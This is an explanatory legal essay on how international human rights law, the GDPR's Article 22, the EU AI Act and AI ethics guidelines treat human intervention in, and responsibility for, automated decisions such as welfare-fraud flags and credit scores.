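# Human Intervention and Attributable Responsibility for Automated Decisions under International Human Rights Law

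## Automated decisions and the duties human rights law creates

An automated decision is a decision about a person in which a computer system's output determines the outcome, either entirely or in effect. Governments use such systems to check benefit claims and to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, employers use them to sort job applications, and banks use them to set credit limits. Human rights bodies, regulators and writers of ethics guidelines commonly ask those who run these systems to ensure two things. The first is human intervention, which means that a person can approve, change, stop or reverse a particular decision. The second is attributable responsibility, which means that an identifiable person or body must answer for the outcome and repair any harm.

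No general human rights treaty explicitly states a right to a human decision. The main treaties date from 1950 and 1966, when machines made few decisions about people. Lawyers who defend the demands for human intervention and attributable responsibility derive them from older, broader duties. How binding each demand is therefore depends on the underlying duty and on the authority of whoever derived the demand from it.

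### From data to a score

Older decision software applies rules that people wrote, such as refusing a claim if savings exceed a limit. Machine learning instead derives its rules from past cases whose outcome is known, such as several hundred thousand old benefit claims labelled fraudulent or honest. Developers turn each claim into numbers (how long it has run, how often the address changed, how high the rent is) and feed these through a formula with many adjustable weights, perhaps thousands in a small model and billions in a large one. The weights start out random, so the first answers are random too. A training procedure compares each answer with the label, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the formula reproduces most of the known outcomes. The developers then test the formula on claims left out of the training to see whether it has captured a general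 pattern or merely memorised the old claims.

The formula gives each new claim a score, for example 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the developers calibrated the model well, about 83 in 100 claims with that score turn out to be fraudulent. Somebody then has to choose the threshold above which claims are flagged. Lowering it catches more fraud but flags more honest people, and raising it does the reverse. Unless the model separates the two groups perfectly, no threshold avoids both errors. Setting it is therefore a policy choice about who bears the mistakes, even when a technician makes it.

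A score of this sort reflects how often past claimants with similar data committed fraud, not whether this claimant did. If people who moved house three times in a year committed fraud more often, moving that often raises the score, even for someone escaping a violent partner. The fraud labels in the data come from past investigations, so if investigators looked hardest at foreigners, the data will contain more detected fraud by foreigners and the model will reproduce that pattern.

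Developers may be unable to predict what a model will do with a given claim, or to explain its output afterwards, because nobody wrote the rule it applies. The rule is spread across the model's weights, and a single weight rarely corresponds to a reason a person would recognise. For example, a person identifies a handwritten 2 by the curve of the stroke, while a program may rely on the shading of particular pixels. Developers can measure how often a model errs on a large sample, but no sample covers every combination of inputs, and error rates change when the population or the benefit rules change. Software can estimate which inputs affected a score most, but only approximately, and a claimant who learns that "address changes" raised the score still does not know whether the inference was fair.

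Layered development makes this worse. Many firms now take a general model that another company trained on vast amounts of data and adapt it with a smaller set of their own examples. The adapting firm usually cannot inspect the original training data, and the original company may never learn that a benefits office is using its model.

### When a flag becomes a decision

Public agencies rely heavily on the difference between a recommendation and a decision. In October 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions began requiring banks to flag accounts whose holders may no longer qualify for benefits. In its announcement, *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, the department said that a flag alone does not show wrongdoing or determine anyone's entitlement. The same month, in a written answer published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026),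 a minister denied that the department uses machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

Yet the department is also testing a machine-learning model that picks claims for review under Universal Credit, a British income benefit, as IBTimes UK reported in *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. These statements are consistent because a review is not a fraud investigation and staff make the decision at the end of it. The distinction matters less to claimants. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab report that 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error, so roughly four in five people reviewed have nothing wrong with their payments. That figure covers reviews in general and does not measure the new model's performance, but it shows that a recommendation can burden people before anyone makes a decision.

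South Africa's social security agency launched a grant in 2020 for people with no income, and checked applicants automatically against bank accounts and government databases. In allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant*, the legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes that regulations of April 2022 made the automated decision definitive in many cases and moved applications wholly online. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million that year. In January 2025 the High Court declared the regulations behind the automated checks invalid. It applied the national constitution, not a treaty, and the government has appealed.

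In many real arrangements between these two, a person formally decides but does whatever the system proposed. These are also automated decisions, because the system's output in effect determines the outcome.

### A welfare agency with a fraud model

A hypothetical welfare agency handles 100,000 claims a month. It uses a fraud model that a software company built on top of another company's general model. Each month the model flags 1,000 claims, of which 600 are fraudulent and 400 are honest. A caseworker must confirm each flag before payment stops, so there is a human "in the loop". If the caseworker confirms every flag, 400 honest people lose the money they live on.

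Four in ten of the model's flags are wrong, although it looks accurate when measured over all claims because it wrongly flags only 4 in every 1,000.

*HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, a report by the UK's National Audit Office, describes a real error rate close to that one. HMRC, the tax authority, compared its child benefit records with airline data to find claimants who had been abroad for more than 12 weeks. The matching used no machine learning. For the first full rollout, in August 2025, officials dropped the pilot's early check against payroll records. By October they had suspended payments to an initial 23,794 claimants, and over 8,000 genuine claimants, about a third of that number, lost their payments without warning. By April 2026 HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

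### The treaties and the rights at stake

International human rights law consists mainly of treaties in which states promise to treat individuals, including their own citizens, in certain ways. Two of these treaties are open to every member of the United Nations, and the UN General Assembly adopted both in the same 1966 resolution. The *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* covers work, social security, food, housing, health and education. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers matters such as liberty, fair trial, privacy and equality before the law. The members of the Council of Europe, a wider body than the European Union, have also accepted the European Convention on Human Rights (1950), which deals mostly with civil and political rights. All three treaties apply to automated decisions as they do to any others. In 2024 the Council of Europe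 opened a separate convention on artificial intelligence for signature.

The civil and political Covenant requires a state to respect and ensure its rights from the day the treaty binds that state. The economic and social Covenant requires a state only to work towards full enjoyment of its rights, "to the maximum of its available resources", but some duties under it are immediate, above all the ban on discrimination.

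Lawyers sort a state's duties under any right into duties to respect, to protect and to fulfil. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the expert body that monitors the economic and social Covenant, applies this classification to benefits in its *General Comment No. 19* (2008). To respect the right, the state must not itself interfere with people's access to social security, so the invented agency must not cut off claimants arbitrarily. To protect it, the state must stop others from interfering. If private companies run part of the benefits system, the state remains responsible and must regulate them, with independent monitoring and penalties. To fulfil the right, the state must set up a working benefits system. The duties to protect and to fulfil are positive obligations, which require the state to act and not merely to refrain from interfering.

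For the 400 honest claimants, several rights come into play:

- Social security and an adequate standard of living (articles 9 and 11 of the economic and social Covenant). The Committee reads article 9 as including protection against arbitrary and unreasonable restriction of existing coverage. Any suspension, in its view, should have reasonable grounds, due process and a basis in national law.
- Privacy and reputation (article 17 of the civil and political Covenant, and article 8 of the European Convention). The model runs on personal data, and a confirmed flag marks someone as a cheat.
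- Equality (article 26 of the civil and political Covenant, and article 2 of its counterpart), if the wrong flags fall mostly on certain groups. Intent is not necessary; a discriminatory effect can be enough.
- A fair hearing (article 14 of the civil and political Covenant, and article 6 of the European Convention), if the agency prosecutes or the dispute reaches a court.
- An effective remedy (article 2 of the civil and political Covenant, and article 13 of the European Convention), which means having the violation examined and repaired.

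Equality is the hardest of these for a claimant to invoke. Researchers at Chatham House, a London policy institute, point out that people usually discover discrimination by comparing their treatment with someone else's. A claimant scored individually by a complex model may have no similar case to compare with their own.

### When a state may limit a right

Most of these rights are not absolute. A state may stop a payment or look into someone's records without violating them if it can show that the interference passes a test lawyers usually divide into four steps: legality, legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality. In *General Comment No. 31* (2004), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, says states must demonstrate that a restriction is necessary, keep it proportionate to a legitimate aim, and never impair the essence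 of the right.

Legality means that a law must authorise the interference, in terms clear enough for people to foresee it. If the hypothetical agency's statute lets an officer stop payment on "reasonable grounds", someone must decide whether a confirmed flag meets that standard when the officer cannot tell what the score is based on. Protecting public money from fraud will usually count as a legitimate aim.

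Necessity is more demanding, because the state must have no milder way to achieve the same aim. When HMRC relaunched its child benefit checks in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments. Once officials have found they can run the scheme with notice, they will struggle to show that suspending payments without notice was ever necessary.

The remaining question is whether the measure is proportionate. HMRC put the savings from its first rollout at £60 million, but income stopped for more than 8,000 households. These totals do not settle the question, because a fortnight's delay followed by full back payment is less serious than three months without rent money. The answer for the 400 therefore depends a good deal on how quickly HMRC corrects its mistakes.

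The four steps are a synthesis made by lawyers, and the treaty wording varies. Articles 19 and 21 of the civil and political Covenant, on expression and assembly, list lawful grounds for restriction. Article 17, on privacy, forbids only "arbitrary or unlawful interference". Article 4 of the economic and social Covenant allows limits set by law that are compatible with the nature of the right and serve solely the general welfare. A few protections, such as the ban on torture, admit no limits. The test does not distinguish between decisions by people and decisions by machines, so deriving a right to human intervention from it requires showing that a decision made without a person fails one of the steps.

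### Whose reading counts

With wording this broad, much depends on who interprets it. The Human Rights Committee has eighteen members, who serve as individuals, not as government delegates. According to *Giving Meaning and Effect to Human Rights*, its main work is to examine states' reports, decide individual complaints and write general comments, which explain how it understands the treaty. Other texts on automated decisions come from quite different authors.

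| Kind of text | Who produces it | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty | States | Binds the states that ratify it |
| Judgment of the European Court of Human Rights | Judges in Strasbourg | Binds the state in the case; guides the others |
| General comment, or views on a complaint | Expert committees under UN treaties | Not binding; courts often give it weight |
| Special rapporteur's report | An independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints | Not binding; persuades by its reasoning |
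| Soft law (declarations, recommendations, guidelines) | States or international organisations | Not binding; may shape later law |

States and courts argue most about general comments. The International Law Commission, the UN's body for codifying international law, noted in its *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018) that the treaties use words like "views" and "recommendations" for such texts, which indicates that the texts are not binding. In a 2008 draft, the Human Rights Committee had proposed that its body of decisions might count as evidence of what states had agreed the Covenant means, but it dropped the idea after several states, including the United States, objected.

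In the *Diallo* case of 2010, the International Court of Justice held that it should ascribe "great weight" to the Human Rights Committee's interpretation, though it was not obliged to follow it. National judges are less consistent. The British House of Lords relied on pronouncements by UN treaty committees in one case about evidence obtained by torture and found them of "no value" in another, within about a year. The International Court relied heavily on the committees in its climate opinion of July 2025, and Sanchez Borjas (2025), in *The ICJ Climate Change Advisory Opinion and the UN Treaty Bodies*, argues that it now treats their work as part of the primary rule of interpretation. That is one scholar's inference, since the Court has never named the rule it relies on.

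In the hypothetical agency's case, a claimant can cite article 9 as binding law if the state has ratified the Covenant. The requirement of due process before a suspension comes from the Committee's comment on that article, and a national judge may adopt or reject it.

The first question is whether a human must be able to intervene before or after the agency stops a payment. The caseworker already could, and 400 honest people still lost their money, so the question includes what that person must know and have the power to do. The second question is who is responsible for the harm to those 400 people. The caseworker pressed the button. The agency is the deployer because it chose to use the model, and the software company that developed and sold the model is the provider. The maker of the general model, the designers who picked the threshold, and the state that signed the treaties were also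 involved, and each of these parties can blame another.

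## What counts as human intervention in a decision

People disagree about whether the hypothetical welfare agency's caseworker "intervenes" by confirming a flag, partly because lawyers, regulators and engineers use the same few phrases for different arrangements. A simple way to tell the arrangements apart is to ask what happens to the claimant if the person involved does nothing.

| Arrangement | Who acts in the welfare agency | If that person does nothing |
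| --- | --- | --- |
| Human in the loop | A caseworker who must confirm each flag | The payment continues |
| Human on the loop | A supervisor who watches the model stop payments and can cancel a stop | The payment stops |
| Human review | An officer who re-examines a stopped payment, usually at the claimant's request | The payment stays stopped |
| Option of dealing with a human | A claimant who chooses to have an officer assess the claim instead of the model | The model assesses the claim |
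| Institutional oversight | An auditor, regulator or court that examines the whole scheme | The scheme runs on unchanged |
| Involvement in training | Investigators whose old findings became the fraud labels | The model has no labels to learn from |

The option of dealing with a human officer from the start differs from human review, though the two are easily confused. The option lets a claimant avoid being scored at all, while review comes only after the claimant has lost the payment, and only if they know enough to complain. A state that moves applications wholly online, as South Africa did with its grant, removes the option of choosing an officer unless it keeps a counter or phone line open.

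Auditors and regulators can end a bad scheme, but they do not decide individual claims. The National Audit Office examined Britain's child benefit checks as a whole and had no power to restore a family's payment. Courts can review a single decision, as when a judge hears one claimant's appeal, or a whole scheme, as when the South African High Court ruled on the regulations behind a system of checks.

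Human involvement in training causes the most confusion, because engineers often call it "human in the loop" too. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who labels the training examples for which a learning system's predictions are least certain. The annotator influences every later score but cannot stop any of them. A software company could therefore truthfully advertise a human in the loop even if nobody looks at any claimant's case.

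### A person in the loop who oversees nothing

Baum and Laux want to replace the idea of a human in the loop with a question about the person's causal role in the decision. A person is *constitutive* of a decision process if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person is *corrective* if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent or change them. Baum and Laux compare the constitutive person to a gate and the corrective person to a switch.

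The difference can depend on what looks like a small design choice. An influential scale of automation from 2000 has a level at which the computer acts if a human approves, and directly above it a level at which the computer acts unless a human vetoes within a limited time. Baum and Laux consider this a change in kind, whereas the scale treats it as one more step towards automation. If the welfare agency replaced its "confirm" button with a "cancel within 24 hours" button, the caseworker would see the same flags as before. But if the caseworker were too busy to review them in time, claimants would lose their income, whereas under the old design the agency's action would only have been delayed.

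Corrective involvement also varies by timing. A supervisor can watch decisions and step in before they take effect, review the logs each week and adjust the model, or set limits in advance (for instance, that the model may never stop payments to a household with a newborn) and revise them with experience. Only stepping in before a decision takes effect can protect a particular claimant from a particular mistake. The classification deals with running systems, so an appeal fits it awkwardly. An officer who restores one payment three weeks later changes a past decision but does not change how the system will behave in future.

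The paper's main argument is that being in the loop does not make someone an overseer, although the same person can take on both roles. It defines overseeing a process as supervising it from outside, whereas a person whose approval the process needs is part of it. An overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor the system, and in a position to intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks it creates. A caseworker who clicks "confirm" a thousand times without judging any of the claims is in the loop but is not overseeing the system.

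A confirmation step guarantees only that somebody acts, not that they know anything about the claim, have time to examine it, or are allowed to say no. This is true even if one rejects the definition of oversight on the grounds that regulators commonly use the word for anyone who supervises a system's decisions, including a person in the loop.

Combining the two roles is also difficult because the caseworker has to clear a queue of cases while critically judging the process they are part of. Even a diligent caseworker may lack an independent view. Baum and Laux distinguish a judge who weighs a risk score against separate knowledge of the case from a clinician who has learned over years, from the warning system itself, what a dangerous patient looks like. A caseworker who learned what fraud looks like from the model's flags resembles the clinician. As a partial remedy, they suggest layers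 of oversight, with different people checking single decisions, overall patterns and legal compliance. In the welfare agency, a separate team that reinvestigated a sample of confirmed flags would soon find that four in ten were wrong, which no caseworker can see from a single file.

Their argument is conceptual, and they concede that there is no agreed measure of how much risk reduction is enough. The analysis is useful for law because it identifies two separate requirements to look for in any statute, that a person take part in the decision and that this person be able to change it for good reasons.

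### From French data law to Article 22

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the legal idea of human intervention to France's data protection law of 6 January 1978. The law barred courts from using an automated personality profile as a basis for decisions that assessed a person's behaviour. Administrations and private bodies could use such a profile in these decisions, but not as the sole basis.

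The European Union adopted a version of the rule in Article 15 of a 1995 directive, a type of law that member states must write into their own legislation. It covered automated processing meant to evaluate "personal aspects" of someone, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied directly across the EU since 25 May 2018, carried the rule forward as Article 22. The GDPR is ordinary EU legislation, not a human rights treaty, but it gives effect to the right to data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Regulators can enforce the GDPR with large fines.

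### Article 22, clause by clause

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly" affects them. The article therefore applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and its effect is serious enough.

Most disputes are about the word "solely". Read literally, it would exempt the welfare agency from Article 22, since a caseworker is involved in every case. The EU's data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines they first adopted in 2017 as the Article 29 Working Party, which the European Data Protection Board has since replaced. Under the guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token, and it must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Routinely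 applying a system's outputs without influencing the result does not take the decision outside Article 22.

The guidelines do not bind courts, but they describe exactly what the caseworker does. The caseworker confirms every flag, although 400 of them are wrong each month. Anyone who considered the relevant data would have rejected some of those, so the agency's decisions are solely automated even though a person clicks to confirm them. Confirming every flag would not by itself prove rubber-stamping if the model were always right.

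A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or status, such as the refusal of a social benefit, so stopping a payment clearly qualifies. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. A flag that only sends a claim for review is harder to classify, because the payment may continue during the review.

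The largest fine so far in such a case followed complaints by Uber drivers. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that 171 French drivers complained that software had deactivated accounts when it detected suspected fraud or when customer ratings fell below a threshold. Persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation, with no human in the decision. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026 under Article 22 and the GDPR's rules on informing people. The effect of deactivation is "similarly significant", though an account is not a legal status, because a driver who loses the account loses an income. In Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), Uber calls the fine disproportionate,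 and its spokesperson says the practices ended in 2021 and 2022 and that current policies include human reviews. The company has appealed, so no court has yet confirmed the authority's reading.

Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions in three situations: when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. A welfare agency has no contract with its claimants, and it cannot easily rely on consent, since people who need the money to live on are hardly free to refuse. It would need a law that authorises automated suspensions.

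The exception used affects which safeguards the claimant gets. Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) lets them at least obtain human intervention, give their side and challenge the decision. Under the exception for decisions authorised by law, that law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but the article does not specify them. The preamble lists human intervention among the safeguards that should exist in every case, but a preamble guides interpretation and does not create a right on its own. So people who depend on the state for their income have a less explicit right to human intervention than credit card applicants. Article 22(4) is stricter about sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, which automated decisions may use only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest, and with safeguards in place.

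Article 22 covers two kinds of human involvement. Article 22(1) encourages organisations to involve a person in decisions, because the article does not apply to genuine human decisions. Article 22(3) provides for human review where the decision remains automated. Baum and Laux criticise Article 22 because its wording concerns only whether a person was present. Their criticism is fair to the text, but the authorities' guidelines require much more than presence.

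### When the score is the decision

Many organisations buy a score from another company and then make the decision themselves. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German consumer credit-scoring company, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the decisions. The regional data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA, so she went to court.

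The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every loan application. The judges reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would escape Article 22 because it did not refuse the loan, and the lender that refused it could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court also treated Article 22(1) as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, as the data protection authorities had argued. An organisation therefore needs an exception before it starts. Otherwise it could continue until somebody objected, and people rarely object when they do not know that software scored them.

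The judgment matters to the welfare agency if the software company runs the model and sends over the scores. The company could then be making automated decisions itself, even if a caseworker approves each result. The Court was discussing contracts, and a benefit is not a contract. Its reasoning about the gap applies equally well to benefits, but that is an inference. The Court also did not define "strongly". A caseworker who confirms every flag clearly draws strongly on the score, but it is much harder to say whether one who rejects a third of them does.

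### How other laws draw the line

Two treaties contain rules close to Article 22, although both are data protection treaties and not general human rights treaties. The Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention, as amended by a 2018 protocol, is known as Convention 108+. Its Article 9 protects a person from a solely automated decision that significantly affects them if nobody has considered their views. An agency would probably comply if it invited the claimant's views and had someone weigh them before stopping the payment, but review by a caseworker who sees only a flag would not help the agency. The requirement does not apply if a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. The protocol needs 38 ratifications to take effect and was still short of that number in 2025.

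The African Union's Malabo Convention was adopted in 2014 and has been in force since 2023 for the states that ratified it. Article 14 prohibits subjecting anyone to a decision with legal or substantial effects that is based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it lists no exceptions and gives no right to human intervention. It also does not define "solely", so an agency could argue that the caseworker's click is enough to make the prohibition inapplicable. National law can be more specific. According to Nairametrics, Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 requires safeguards that let people obtain human intervention, express their views and contest the decision, much as Article 22(3) of the GDPR does.

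China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 comes closest to giving people the option of dealing with a human. When an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, Article 24 lets them demand an explanation and refuse to have the decision made by automated means alone, but they have to invoke these rights themselves. Refusing would be of little use to the 400 honest claimants unless they knew that a model was involved and refused before the payment stopped.

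Britain has moved away from the EU's default. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D, which, Rijo notes, took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits where sensitive data are involved. The law firm Mills & Reeve points out in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) that a company can rely on its own "legitimate interests", which the EU's three exceptions do not allow. The company must still tell people about the decision and let them contest it, including through human review.

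The British definition is in one respect more explicit than the EU's. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The statute's wording is enough, without guidelines, to establish that a caseworker who confirms every automated result is not meaningfully involved. However, ministers can make regulations that specify what does or does not count as meaningful, so a future government could weaken the requirement without a new Act.

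California has the most detailed requirements for what the person must do. Under its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making, a human is involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The caseworker has that authority but does not meet the other two conditions. The duties in these rules apply from January 2027 and cover only businesses, so a public welfare agency would fall outside them.

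### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

These laws focus on the decision and the person it affects, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 focuses on the product. The Act classifies certain AI systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

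Baum and Laux argue that a well-run arrangement under Article 14 may protect people better than the formal human presence that Article 22's wording seems to demand. In the welfare agency, the provider would have to build a screen that helps the caseworker see what a score of 0.83 does and does not mean, and the agency would have to train the caseworker to use it. But Article 14 gives the 400 claimants no right to ask for a person and sets no minimum number of corrections, so a well-trained caseworker could keep confirming everything. Article 14 also rarely requires a person in the loop. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

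These duties do not yet apply. High-risk systems used for benefits decisions were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers amended the Act that summer. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use, including these, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Until December 2027, the fraud model's provider has no binding duty under Article 14, and Article 22 remains the claimants' strongest EU rule on human intervention.

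### The proposed change to Article 22

The amendment that postponed the AI Act's duties was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Another part, still under negotiation, would amend the GDPR. The Commission's proposal would rewrite Article 22 to list when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of opening with a right not to be subject to them. It would also state that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

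Critics and practitioners disagree about how much the proposed change matters. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, sees a move away from a general ban. *The data omnibus*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes it as minor flexing. The new opening probably changes little, since the Court already reads the current one as a prohibition with the same three exceptions. The contract clause changes more. At present, a bank with staff who could assess a loan has trouble showing that it *needs* a machine to decide. Under the proposal, that difficulty would disappear, and human review at the applicant's request would in effect replace a person in the loop. This would affect banks, landlords and platforms like Uber, but not the welfare agency, which cannot use the contract exception.

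The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, at first resisted. The German news site netzpolitik.org reported in *Datenschutz-Reform* that the Council's first draft, from February 2026, would delete the Commission's change, and the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By May, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, the preamble restated the individual's right not to be subject to automated processing. The Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 22 June, does the same but also appears to keep the Commission's point about contracts. If so, the Council had restored the language of a right but accepted the change with the larger practical effect.

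The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026 in document ST 14756/26, which White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* identifies as its negotiating text. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* summarize the position. They cover the definition of personal data, research, cookies and breach notices, but do not list Article 22 among the changes. This suggests the Council did not regard Article 22 as a major item, but does not show whether the June wording on contracts survived.

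Parliament's committees on civil liberties and on industry published a joint draft report in June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the report largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. Parliament had not yet agreed its position when the Council announced its own in October, and negotiations between the two cannot begin until Parliament does. Meanwhile, Article 22 applies as the EU adopted it in 2016.

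## What ethics guidelines ask for and the reasons they give

Laws such as Article 22 set out when an organisation must involve a person in a decision, but they contain little about why. Expert groups and governments have written more about the reasons in ethics guidelines, which are soft law. Five international texts from 2019 to 2024 matter most here, and their recommendations differ noticeably.

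### How much human involvement

In April 2019 a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The first of its seven requirements is "human agency and oversight", and the group accepted several ways of meeting it. A person may be in the loop, able to intervene in every decision, though the group thought this "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". A person may be on the loop, which the group defined as intervening during the system's design and monitoring it in use. Or a person may be "in command", deciding when and how to use the system, and whether to use it at all.

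The group's "on the loop" is looser than the arrangement in which a supervisor can reverse a decision to stop a payment, because it can include an engineer's earlier changes to the design, which don't help a claimant whose payment has just been stopped. The group also said that the less oversight people can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance a system needs. A welfare agency could therefore follow the guidelines without having caseworkers confirm the model's flags, if its managers decided which claims the model handles and tested it heavily.

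A month later, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich states, adopted the first intergovernmental text on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It originally listed "capacity for human determination" among the safeguards for human rights and democratic values. In May 2024 ministers replaced this with "capacity for human agency and oversight", and added that safeguards should address misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose. The agency would be using its model outside its intended purpose if it had bought the model to pick claims for review and then used it to stop payments.

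"Determination" suggests that a person settles the matter, while "oversight" requires only that someone supervises. In its report preparing the revision, the OECD (2024) justified the new wording by the risk of misuse but did not explain why it dropped "determination". The change may be only redrafting, but it gives claimants a weaker phrase to quote. Ministers added that people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. This covers a system that does not work as it should, but is of little use to a single claimant disputing a payment.

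UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) goes further, calling for "final human determination" where a decision's impact is irreversible or difficult to reverse, or where life and death may be at stake. A later paragraph adds that, "as a rule", life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems, which leaves room for exceptions. Whether stopping a welfare benefit is "difficult to reverse" is debatable, because a benefits agency can repay the money but cannot undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

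UNESCO also wants people to have access to the reasons for any decision affecting their rights, and to be able to make submissions to a designated member of staff who is "able to review and correct the decision". This review applies to companies as well as public bodies, whether or not the decision was solely automated.

In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024, UN member states commit to a "human-centric" approach to digital technologies, with "effective human oversight" over their whole life cycle, but they leave open who should oversee what. The African Union's Executive Council endorsed the *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) in July 2024, as Infojustice reports. The strategy names "human rights and human dignity" among its guiding principles. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, it calls on member states to write national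 strategies and build governance frameworks suited to local conditions. How it applies to a particular decision will therefore depend largely on national governments.

### Who should answer for the outcome

The EU expert group treated responsibility as a condition of fairness. It wrote that for people to contest a decision, "the entity accountable for the decision must be identifiable", but it did not say which entity that should be.

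The OECD makes "AI actors" accountable according to their roles, the context and the state of the art. It defines these actors as everyone who plays an active role in a system's life cycle, including individuals who deploy or operate it. In the welfare agency, that covers the software company and the agency, and arguably also the caseworker. The OECD asks all of them to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that somebody can later work out what happened. This helps an investigator find the person who chose the threshold, but it does not settle whether that person or their employer should be held liable.

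UNESCO uses the firmest wording, saying that states should ensure that it is always possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility, at any stage of a system's life, "to physical persons or to existing legal entities". The word "existing" prevents a company from naming the model itself as the responsible party, and UNESCO later states that AI systems should not receive legal personality. UNESCO presents human oversight as following from this duty, and for that reason extends it beyond individuals to "inclusive public oversight". On this view, a reviewer is useful partly because somebody must be able to answer for the decision.

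UNESCO's list of AI actors, however, includes researchers, programmers, end-users, companies and universities, and it gives each of them responsibility "corresponding to their role". This ensures that someone answers to the 400 honest claimants but does not identify who. The African Union aims to "reinforce accountability in the design and development of AI solutions". This wording emphasises the makers, and an agency that buys a finished model neither designs nor develops it.

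### What the surveys counted

Before most of the intergovernmental texts existed, two large surveys measured how common these demands were. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, used a systematic search to find 84 documents by companies, governments, professional bodies and others, and coded their contents under eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84. Responsibility appeared in 60, freedom and autonomy in 34, and dignity in 13.

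The 60 documents that mentioned responsibility rarely defined it. They also differed on who should bear it, naming developers, designers, institutions or industry. Some differed on whether an AI system could itself be accountable in a human-like way, an idea UNESCO later rejected.

Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published *Principled Artificial Intelligence* in 2020. They selected 36 prominent documents and sorted their principles into eight themes. Accountability appeared in 35 documents (97 per cent). Human control of technology, which Jobin and her co-authors had not counted separately, appeared in 25 (69 per cent). A document counted towards this theme if it contained any one of several ideas, including human review of an automated decision and the ability to opt out of one, so not all 25 necessarily support a right to human review.

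A larger survey, *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023) by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, covered 200 documents. Accountability was again among the five most common principles.

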